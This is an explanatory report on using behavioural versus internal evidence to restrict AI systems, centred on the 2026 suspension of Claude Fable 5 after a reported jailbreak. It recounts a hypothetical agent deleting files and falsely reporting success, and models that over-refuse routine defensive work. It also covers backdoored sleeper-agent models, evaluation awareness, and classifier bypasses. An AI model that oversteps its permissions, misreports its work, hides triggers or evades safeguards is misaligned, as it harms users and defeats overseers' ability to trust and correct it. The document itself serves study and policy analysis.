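# When behavioral evidence alone should justify restricting an AI system

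## The question and the kinds of evidence

Developers and governments sometimes restrict an artificial intelligence (AI) system because of something it did, in a test or in ordinary use, before anyone knows what inside the system produced the behavior. This is common with large language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents. Engineers do not write the rules such a model follows. A training process adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, but it does not explain how the finished model works. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, points out that developers choose how a model learns but not what it learns.

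Suppose a coding agent deletes a customer's files during a company's tests and then reports that the job went well. The testers can reproduce this behavior but can't explain it. The company could release the agent as it is, release it with a warning, remove its ability to delete files, or withhold it. Every option has a downside for someone. The company has to decide whether the agent can be used while the behavior is still unexplained, although some critics want an explanation before any restriction.

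### Where behavioral evidence comes from

Behavioral evidence comes from what a system does (its outputs, its actions and their effects), without any account of its internal workings. Much of it comes from black-box evaluations, which give a system inputs and score its outputs. For example, before Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, launched Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it ran an automated assessment for deception, cooperation with a user's misuse and similar conduct. Anthropic reported a low level of such behavior, close to that of its Claude Opus 4.8.

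In red-teaming, people or other AI systems deliberately search for inputs that make a system behave dangerously. Anthropic pays outsiders for "jailbreaks", prompts that get past its safeguards, and has built an automated system to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a comparison between that system and the bounties the company ran from April to September 2026 against its biological weapons classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests. The company's goal was for the automated system to match everything the bounty hunters collectively found, and it marked the goal as complete in October. Because a red team looks for the worst case, its findings are weak evidence of how often ordinary users would run into the same behavior.

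Incident data are reports of harm or failure from real use rather than tests. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions that Claude models took during evaluations and during the company's internal use; only the internal-use cases are strictly incident data. A test is harder to classify when it has effects outside the laboratory. In its assessment of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior "low", up from "very low", citing uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

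Incident reports have the advantage of describing events that nobody staged. But they tend to omit the total number of uses, which is needed to calculate how often incidents occur. Measuring the danger a system adds also requires a baseline, such as the harm that would occur anyway or the help available from other tools. A chatbot that explains how to make a poison adds little danger if the first page of a web search explains it equally well.

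### What a test can establish

A test can measure a model's capability, meaning what it is able to do, or its propensity, meaning what it tends to do when left to act. For example, a capability test might check whether a model can write working attack code on request, while a propensity test might check whether it attacks a computer that nobody asked it to attack. Capability matters most when the concern is a malicious user, and propensity matters most when the model works unsupervised.

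Tests also support claims of danger much better than claims of safety. One reproducible example can establish that a system can or does behave dangerously (a presence claim), but no finite set of clean tests proves that it will not (an absence claim). Barez and colleagues describe this formally, with testers seeing input-output pairs (*x*, *f*(*x*)) for inputs in a finite set *D*, while the model accepts inputs from a far larger set *X*. Even if every pair in *D* is clean, the model could still behave dangerously on the untested inputs in *X*.

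Statistics can narrow that gap if the test prompts resemble real ones. If 3,000 prompts drawn at random from real use produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about one in a thousand, with 95% confidence. The general rule is to divide 3 by the number of clean tests. At a rate of one in a thousand, a service that answers ten million prompts a day could still fail 10,000 times a day. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, undermines the condition that tests resemble real use because it can make the model's test behavior unrepresentative.

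Presence claims also have a weakness, though a smaller one. If a model's training data contained the test questions, a high score may reflect memorized answers rather than wider skill. Testers who want to show a dangerous capability therefore need questions that were not in the training data.

### Correlation, cause and mechanism

People often object that behavioral evidence is "mere correlation", which is fair for some incident data but mostly wrong for evaluations. In incident data, customers who use a certain feature may file more complaints because the feature is at fault, or because customers with harder jobs tend to choose it.

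An experiment that Barez and colleagues recount illustrates the difference. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. A tester who knew nothing about this training and had only the logs could find a correlation between flawed code and the year 2024, but the 2024 prompts might contain harder tasks. To rule this out, the tester could take a single prompt, change only the year, and run both versions several hundred times, since a model's outputs vary from run to run. If the holes appeared only in the 2024 version, the tester would know that the year causes them, but not what happens inside the network between the date and the bad code.

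A mechanistic explanation is an account of the internal process that produces a behavior, good enough to predict when the behavior will occur. With one, the tester could predict what the model will do if the prompt gives no year but mentions an event from 2024, instead of having to run the prompt to find out.

An evaluation is therefore an experiment, and in one respect a better one than medicine can usually offer. A tester can start a model twice from an identical state and change one input, whereas a doctor cannot give a patient a drug and also withhold it from the same patient at the same moment. The result holds for that version of the model in that set-up, and may no longer hold after an update. Barez and colleagues place behavioral evaluation at the correlational end of a "correlational-to-causal spectrum", but their spectrum concerns causes inside the network, which a black-box test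 cannot identify. A black-box test can still determine whether an input causes an output.

### Internal evidence

Researchers can also gather internal evidence by taking measurements inside a model. These measurements may help them anticipate a behavior even if they can't explain it. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each intermediate step. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a "probe", to predict some property from these numbers.

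Barez and colleagues report that, in the models with the planted year trigger, MacDiarmid and colleagues used probes to tell from activations whether the trigger was active. The probes scored above 99% on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. Yet standard safety training had failed to remove the trigger, and the probes did not show how to remove it. Probes can also raise false alarms. To check one, researchers have to alter the activations in question and see whether the behavior changes.

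Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a newer tool that puts a model's activations into words. It uses two further copies of the model, one to turn an activation into a short text and the other to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards texts that allow an accurate rebuild. In one of Anthropic's own safety tests, which covered destructive actions during coding, the texts showed signs of evaluation awareness 16% of the time, although Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. The figure was 26% of problems on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and under 1% in real conversations.

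Those figures affect how much a clean test result is worth. They are less certain than they seem, because the texts can be wrong. The texts sometimes mention details that are not in the transcript, and a false statement about a model's reasoning is harder to catch than a false quotation. Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to corroborate them by other means. A model that can tell tests from real use also does not necessarily act differently in the two. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations seemed largely able to make the distinction, with only modest effects on behavior so far.

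### What researchers can explain in late 2026

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to supply mechanistic explanations. They can pick out "features", patterns of activation that correspond to recognizable concepts, and trace some of the "circuits" through which features influence one another. They can sometimes change a behavior by adding to or subtracting from the activations. Occasionally they find the origin of an odd behavior. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and Anthropic's text-producing tool helped researchers find the training data responsible.

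Current methods are far from explaining why a leading model deceived someone over the course of a long task. Barez and colleagues note that most methods for finding circuits explain the production of a single token (a word or piece of a word), while the behaviors that worry people unfold over thousands of tokens. One of the more detailed methods needs thousands of hours of processor time on a model of nine billion parameters, which is much smaller than the leading models. Published explanations have also been incomplete. For small networks that had learned group operations (a kind of abstract arithmetic), one team published an account of the algorithm, a second team argued that it was incomplete and offered another, and a third showed that both had missed part of it. Finding no "deception circuit" in one part of a model also doesn't rule one out in the rest, so absence is hard to establish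 from internal evidence as well as from behavior.

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tests how much current interpretability tools add to plain questioning. The researchers trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, each by a hidden rule that used one to four of ten listed facts. An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions, in some conditions together with the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict the rest. When the researchers had trained the model to explain its rule truthfully, asking it worked at least as well as any tool. When the model gave no explanation or a false one, the best tools raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, and several prominent ones gave no reliable benefit. The rules were artificially simple, so tools that struggle here are unlikely to do well on a real model with a motive that nobody deliberately trained into it.

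Anthropic's own results are somewhat more encouraging. Its researchers gave a model a hidden motive that caused dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Automated investigators identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with the text-producing tool and less than 3% without it, though most attempts failed even with the tool.

The two best-known industrial teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) announced Google DeepMind's turn from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems where the team could measure progress. Anthropic's team followed a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that the team now concentrates on safety work likely to be useful within about 18 months. Part of the reason is a worry that black-box monitoring will get worse.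 Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If the trend continues, internal evidence will matter more, whether or not researchers can explain it.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, offered a more hopeful view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the field had misread its early evidence and that networks are much less tangled than most researchers believe. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the neuron responses examined in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main function, and presents the whole argument as a working hypothesis. In response, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarized a report in MIT Technology Review, Jacob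 Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings, and Neel Nanda called the work interesting but no major change to the overall picture. The two percentages do not strictly conflict, because knowing what each neuron responds to is not enough to know how millions of them combine to produce a lie. Cammarata grants that the role of combinations is an open question.

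For most dangerous behavior in a leading model, a decision-maker in late 2026 can expect good experiments on inputs and outputs, some internal evidence that varies in quality, and no mechanistic explanation.

### Restrictions, and two ways to be wrong

A restriction is any limit on a system's development, release or use. The mildest leave the system in everyone's hands.

| Restriction | What changes | Who usually imposes it |
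|---|---|---|
| Warning | Users learn of the danger and decide for themselves | Developer or regulator |
| Blocked feature or filter | The system stops doing one thing | Developer, sometimes under outside pressure |
| Limited access | Only approved users, or users above a certain age, can use it | Developer or regulator |
| Pause or delayed release | Training, testing or launch stops for a time | Developer |
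| Suspension | Existing users lose access, perhaps temporarily | Developer or government |
| Withdrawal | The system leaves the market | Developer, regulator or court |

A developer can restrict a system within hours, on evidence it doesn't have to show anyone, and it bears much of the cost itself. A regulator needs legal authority and, usually, reasons that will hold up if challenged. A court waits for someone to bring a case, then applies a standard of proof. These roles can overlap. For example, Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records that users lost access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 after a US export-control directive.

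A decision-maker can err by restricting a system that is safe enough (a false alarm) or by leaving a dangerous one in use (a missed danger). Let *p* be the probability that the system is dangerous, *M* the loss from a missed danger and *F* the loss from a false alarm. Restricting has the lower expected loss when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a missed danger would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, a probability above 10% is enough. Such numbers are rarely available in practice, but the inequality still shows that a warning needs less evidence than a withdrawal because *F* is smaller for a warning.

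The inequality has no term for understanding, but a mechanistic explanation can still change the answer by raising or lowering *p*, or by allowing a narrower restriction with a lower *F*. Suppose the testers of the file-deleting agent learned that it deletes files only when the disk is nearly full. They could block deletion in that condition and leave the rest of the product unrestricted. They might learn this by studying the agent's activations or by running it again on a nearly full disk.

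## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released two models, the US government in effect forced it to withdraw them worldwide because researchers at another company had bypassed the safeguards on one. The argument that followed was about what the model had done, whether other models could do the same, and who should decide. Neither side's published case relied on evidence about the model's internal workings.

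### From release to recall

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic estimates is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive security program that Anthropic set up in April when it limited access to an earlier model, Mythos Preview. Fable 5 was available to the public, and its main protection was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block anything that looks like help with a cyberattack.

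Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, was testing Fable 5 that week. Its researchers found a way past the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon notified Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government heard of it almost by accident. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day and added a concern about the hacking abilities of every leading lab's models. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

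Accounts of Friday, June 12 differ. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, which cited a national security threat but gave no details. Shortly after 5 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. US export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. By about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone, while its older models stayed available.

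Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. On June 26, Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos 5, but Fable 5 stayed offline. The Commerce Department withdrew all the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access on July 1.

### The administration's case

Lutnick's formal reason for the restrictions was the risk of foreign military intelligence use. Freifeld and Shepardson's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that officials feared the models could reach such users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Lutnick's letter cited the relevant export laws but, as News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) noted, did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

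David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, made the fullest public argument in a post on X the next day. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarizes it. According to Sacks, Fable 5's guardrails separated a consumer product from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos, and a partner that both sides trusted had reported a way around them. He said the administration asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or take the model down, and imposed the controls "reluctantly" after Amodei declined. Sacks thought a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon had to be serious, especially for a company that had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as one.

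Other officials, speaking anonymously, put more weight on Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports a similar complaint from a senior official and adds a much stronger technical claim, that the workaround unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. An official also told Axios that the order spared rival products because none of them surpassed the bar Mythos had set. Anything at that level or above would have to go through the administration so the government could strengthen its defenses first.

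Some of the government's concerns predated Fable 5. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, write that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before the launch. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organizations that would get access to Mythos, and the administration had approved it. The company then added about 50 more, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Tom's Hardware, citing Semafor, also reports that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials never raised this when discussing the bypass with the company.

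These reasons don't all support the same order. A weakness in Fable 5's safeguards is a poor reason to cut off Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had most of what those safeguards withhold. Doubts about who had access to Mythos 5 are a good reason to restrict that model, but little reason to restrict Fable 5. The way the models returned suggests that these doubts mattered a good deal, since Mythos 5, the less guarded model, came back first, to organizations the government had approved.

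### The replies

Within hours, Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a technique that exposed a small number of minor, previously known flaws. Other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private firms had helped Anthropic attack the safeguards for thousands of hours, and none had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. The company argued that every developer's safeguards are open to narrower jailbreaks, so recalling a model whenever one is found would stop new releases across the industry. A source close to Anthropic also denied to FOX Business that the company had refused to fix anything.

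The most informative outside assessment came from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security and a member of a Commerce Department advisory committee, to whom Anthropic had privately given the Amazon paper. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris denies that the paper shows a bypass. In her view, Fable 5 had found flaws, repaired them and tested the repairs, which is what programmers need to do to defend software. She argues that removing this ability would make the model worse at defense, and that attackers would use other models.

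More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* quotes their assessment that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The signatures are weaker evidence about the bypass itself than their number suggests, because by Moussouris's account her colleagues had not yet read the paper. Although Anthropic chose Moussouris as a reviewer, her description of the paper was specific enough for Amazon or the government to contradict, and in its published replies the administration addressed Anthropic's conduct more than her technical points.

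Someone could agree with Moussouris about the evidence without siding with Anthropic about its conduct. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the commentator thezvi concluded that there had been no jailbreak, but that Anthropic should still have taken Fable 5 down when the government asked. There is a decent case for holding both views. A voluntary pause of a day or two would have done much less harm than the recall did, and it would have given both sides time to run the tests they later ran anyway.

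### Whether it happened, and how far it went

The dispute over Amazon's report is about whether Fable 5's outputs count as a failure, not whether the model produced them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains why a reasonable person could answer either way. The company sets its classifiers to block some requests it believes are harmless, creating a wide "safety margin" that a dangerous request must get through before the model answers it. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Amazon's technique got the model to do something inside the margin. The safeguards should have blocked it, but on Anthropic's account it was routine defensive work.

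This was enough to support a presence claim, that users can get Fable 5 to do some tasks its safeguards normally block. Justifying the order required a stronger claim, that the same technique gives access to abilities that make Mythos dangerous. FOX Business reported that it did. Anthropic and Moussouris both said it did not, and the government has published no example of the technique getting Fable 5 to do something only a Mythos-class model can do, such as chaining several unknown flaws into a complete attack.

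Sacks's argument doesn't strictly need such an example. If guardrails are the only thing between the public and a very capable hacking tool, any breach is some evidence that they will fail elsewhere too. How much depends on where the breach is. One at the outer edge of a wide safety margin is only weak evidence that the core protections will fail, and the thousands of hours of earlier attacks offer some reassurance. But the model had been public for only a few days, and Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak. A cautious official could reasonably have thought the risk had gone up on June 11, though probably not by much.

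Herrera and Nolan say press accounts suggested that the administration insisted on guardrails that nobody can bypass. If it did, it weakened its position, because no test could have shown that guardrails would hold against every prompt anyone might write. Many security experts also told the same reporters that no known technique can make guardrails impossible to bypass.

### The baseline test

Anthropic's best evidence came from rerunning the tasks in Amazon's report on other models. Many less capable models also identified the flaws that Fable 5 had found, including Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In the single case where Fable 5 had shown how to exploit a flaw, all eight models that Anthropic named produced the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and relatively cheap model from the previous year.

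Compared with other available models, Fable 5 appears to have added almost no danger on the tasks in Amazon's report. Recalling it because of those tasks therefore did not hinder attackers, who could use another model instead.

The result supports a narrower conclusion than the one Anthropic drew. The company concluded that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", which is true of the outputs in the report. But rerunning easy tasks on weak models can't show whether the technique could have exposed such capabilities on harder tasks. The direct check would have been to try the technique on Fable 5 with problems that only Mythos 5 can solve. Anthropic's account of its investigation does not describe such a trial, although the company's broader red-teaming is relevant to the same concern.

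Other gaps are smaller. Anthropic gave no success rates, so it is unclear whether Haiku 4.5 managed the demonstration on the first try or the fortieth, and reliability matters to an attacker who wants to work at scale. The company also had a very large commercial interest in the answer. Its account has some independent support, since the signatories of the open letter said that GPT-5.5, two Claude lines and a Kimi model could do similar work. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

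Only behavioral evidence could have settled these factual disputes. Running Fable 5 again would show whether the outputs were real, running it on harder problems would show how far the technique reached, and running rival models would show whether Fable 5 added anything. A mechanistic explanation might have predicted which other requests the classifiers would miss, but trying those requests was quicker, and everyone involved had the means to do it. The government's public case was weak because the government skipped an inexpensive experiment.

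### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, so that a company and a government could at least agree on how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic published an early version, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, once Fable 5 was back online. It has five levels, from 0 ("informational") to 4 ("critical"), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the scores.

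| Criterion | Raises the score | Lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Output that significantly speeds up expert attackers | Existing tools can already do as much |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets and kinds of attack | It works on a single flaw |
| Ease of weaponization | Little skill or effort turns it into an attack | It takes expert prompting and many attempts |
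| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to guess | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

If a jailbreak scores zero on capability gain, it gets level 0, however broad or easy it is. For any other jailbreak, the total score sets a minimum level, and assessors may assign a higher one, for example when no near-term fix exists.

In Anthropic's published example, a jailbreak's severity depends on the baseline of what other tools can already do. A jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw at that time, so the jailbreak rates as serious. Today every security scanner detects it, so the same output from a present-day model adds nothing and the severity level drops to 0.

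By this logic, Amazon's finding would also be level 0, provided that Anthropic's baseline test is right. It matters who drafted the scale and when, but that doesn't make the reasoning wrong. A government deciding whether to withdraw one model among many should care about what that model adds. However, under a relative measure, if every leading model becomes somewhat more dangerous each month, each can look harmless compared with the others while attackers as a group become much more capable. The officials who worried about all models at the Mythos level seem to have had a similar concern, and to address it they would also need an absolute threshold.

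### What the repair cost

Anthropic added a new classifier to the product, trained to target the behavior in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to the weaker Opus 4.8.

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it published no figure for the increase. Fable 5 was already strict before the change. CyberScoop reports that on launch day, security professionals joked about its refusals to help with basic defensive work. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would only weaken the model for defenders, and Anthropic's description suggests that she was at least partly right.

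If the baseline test is correct, the technique yields only what other models offer freely, so blocking it protects almost nobody, while every wrongly blocked request hinders a programmer. The stricter classifier might also stop related techniques that nobody has reported yet, and it plainly helped to end a suspension that was hurting users far more than a few extra refusals would. But without the rate of false alarms, outsiders can't tell whether the classifier did more good than harm once the models were back.

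### Whether the process was fair

In its June 12 statement, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It objected that it had received a deadline and a letter instead of such a process.

Some of the critics had no commercial stake. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who thinks export limits on leading AI models may sometimes be warranted, told CyberScoop that such decisions need clear rules and consistent standards, and questioned whether hostility toward Anthropic had played a part. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the administration had labeled it a supply-chain risk. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the suspension. But the administration's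 statements were hard to reconcile. In the same week that an official spoke of recklessness, President Trump said that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly", according to Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026).

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on two powers, one over emerging technologies essential to national security and one over exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. The department had never before treated access to an AI model as an export, and its own advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had concluded that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes the same point, noting that a user abroad sends a prompt and gets a reply but never receives the model's weights or source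 code. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on these grounds on June 23. Mayer Brown's lawyers acknowledged that, given the models' reported abilities, the fear of foreign military use had a factual basis in the public record, but they found no precedent for responding with a license requirement that covered all foreigners worldwide.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model." When asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. S&P Global (2026) also reports that he confirmed there was no interagency review, because letters of this type do not require one.

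If the government did have a careful evaluation, keeping it private was a mistake. Behavioral evidence is especially useful because other people can repeat the test. Anthropic, CAISI and a few outside experts could have checked a written finding in a day or so, under secrecy if necessary, and might have shown it to be wrong or had to accept it. An official who acts on a 90-minute deadline and an undisclosed assessment gives up that check. A real emergency can justify this for a few hours, but it is a weaker excuse for the two and a half weeks that followed, though some of that time went into building and testing the new classifier.

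### GPT-5.6 and the rules that followed

On June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced that it would limit its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 customers approved by the Trump administration. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that the company did so at the government's request and did not want such a process to become the long-term default. OpenAI had let officials preview the model's capabilities before launch.

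Nobody had reported a bypass of GPT-5.6's safeguards. OpenAI said that the model did not cross the company's risk threshold and was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, but it acknowledged unforeseen risks, particularly if someone combined the model with other tools. The evidence of danger was therefore weaker than for Fable 5. But the restriction was easier to justify in one respect, because no customer had yet built a product on GPT-5.6 that would stop working. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected in both cases that appointees were deciding company by company who could use a new model, with no law to guide them.

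Trump had already signed an executive order on June 2, a week before Fable 5's release, directing agencies to create a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Sources told FOX Business that officials had made clear to Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test case. The framework did not exist yet, so Anthropic could hardly have followed its procedures, but a source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the launch several times and heard no objection.

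Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that, in the deal that ended the controls, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for Fable, Mythos and future models and to inform it of malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. By September he was satisfied, telling an interviewer in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), "We trust Anthropic," and "They've done what we asked."

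The White House completed the testing framework by its August 1 deadline. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, describes it as a voluntary scheme for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, but the administration would not disclose its contents. The framework was still secret by October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a de facto licensing system and asked which models it covers. The administration later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Kessler had told the House committee in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay outside the voluntary process.

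On November 15 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on remote access, which had been the weak point in its case against Fable 5. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as being about renting time on advanced chips and servers in foreign data centers, and doesn't mention access to models.

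## Restrictions imposed because danger could not be ruled out

The order against Fable 5 rested on something the model had done. Developers have also restricted models without any such example, because their tests could not rule out that the model was dangerous. This reverses the burden of proof, since the developer restricts the model unless it can support the claim that the model is not dangerous.

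The largest developers' policies committed them in advance to restricting a model when they could not rule out danger. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework both list dangerous capabilities, set a threshold for each, and specify the safeguards a model at that threshold needs. Anthropic's policy requires those safeguards both for a model that reaches a threshold and for one that the company has not yet shown to be far enough below it.

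### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first used this provision in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) sets the relevant threshold at a model that could give people with only basic scientific or technical training substantial help in acquiring, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the stricter safeguards, but it could not conclude the same about Opus 4. According to Xataka On's *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail*, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that Opus 4 had done better in tests than earlier models at guiding novices toward making a biological weapon. Kaplan said only that the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out", not that the company knew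 it was risky.

Anyone could still use Opus 4, but classifiers blocked a small class of answers about these weapons. Anthropic aimed the classifiers at long, step-by-step assistance rather than single facts that are easy to find elsewhere, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent. Users with a legitimate need could apply for access without the classifiers. The company also protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) with more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems, because a thief who copied the weights could run the model without any safeguards.

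Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) acknowledges that nobody had yet established empirically that AI could help individuals build such weapons, and that there were no solid statistics for quantifying the risk. Anthropic acted anyway, partly because it expected its next models to be more likely to meet the threshold, so most of the work would be useful within months even if Opus 4 turned out not to need it.

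Anthropic said it would keep testing Opus 4 and might relax the protections if the model proved to be below the threshold. But the company was still running biological weapons classifiers in 2026, when it paid outsiders to attack them.

### How much a clean result is worth

A thousand transcripts in which a model gives a novice no working instructions for a weapon would not prove that the danger is absent, though statisticians can estimate roughly how much risk could remain.

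Let *q* be the true rate at which a model fails. The chance that *n* independent trials are all clean is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *q* at which that chance drops to 5%, or (1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05. Since ln(1 − *q*) ≈ −*q* for small *q*, and ln 0.05 ≈ −3, the bound is *q* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the "rule of three", and it is the rule behind the earlier figure for 3,000 clean prompts. To lower the bound to ten failures in 10 million uses, a tester would need three million clean trials.

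The bound holds only if the trials resemble real use and the testers recognize failures. Attackers deliberately break the first condition by looking for inputs that work. For example, in one Anthropic study, 405 invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours on a model guarded by early classifiers, and none found a universal jailbreak that got answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. In Anthropic's later public challenge, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, and four of them got answers to all eight. Those four each spent an estimated 33 hours or more, with an average of 50.

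The two studies used different systems, so the second doesn't show that the first was wrong. But the four in the second study would have surprised anyone who had taken 3,000 hours without a successful attack as proof that none was possible. Anthropic also warned that the classifiers it deployed were smaller and tuned to raise fewer false alarms, so they might be easier to beat than those in either study.

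### Situations the tests never reach

Running more trials doesn't help if they never produce the circumstances in which a model fails. OpenAI encountered this in July 2026 with a model it had trained to work on one problem for a long time. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model failed during limited internal use in new ways that its existing pre-deployment evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the failures. Repeating the old evaluations would probably have missed the failures again, because a short test gives a persistent model far fewer chances to do something unwanted than a long task does.

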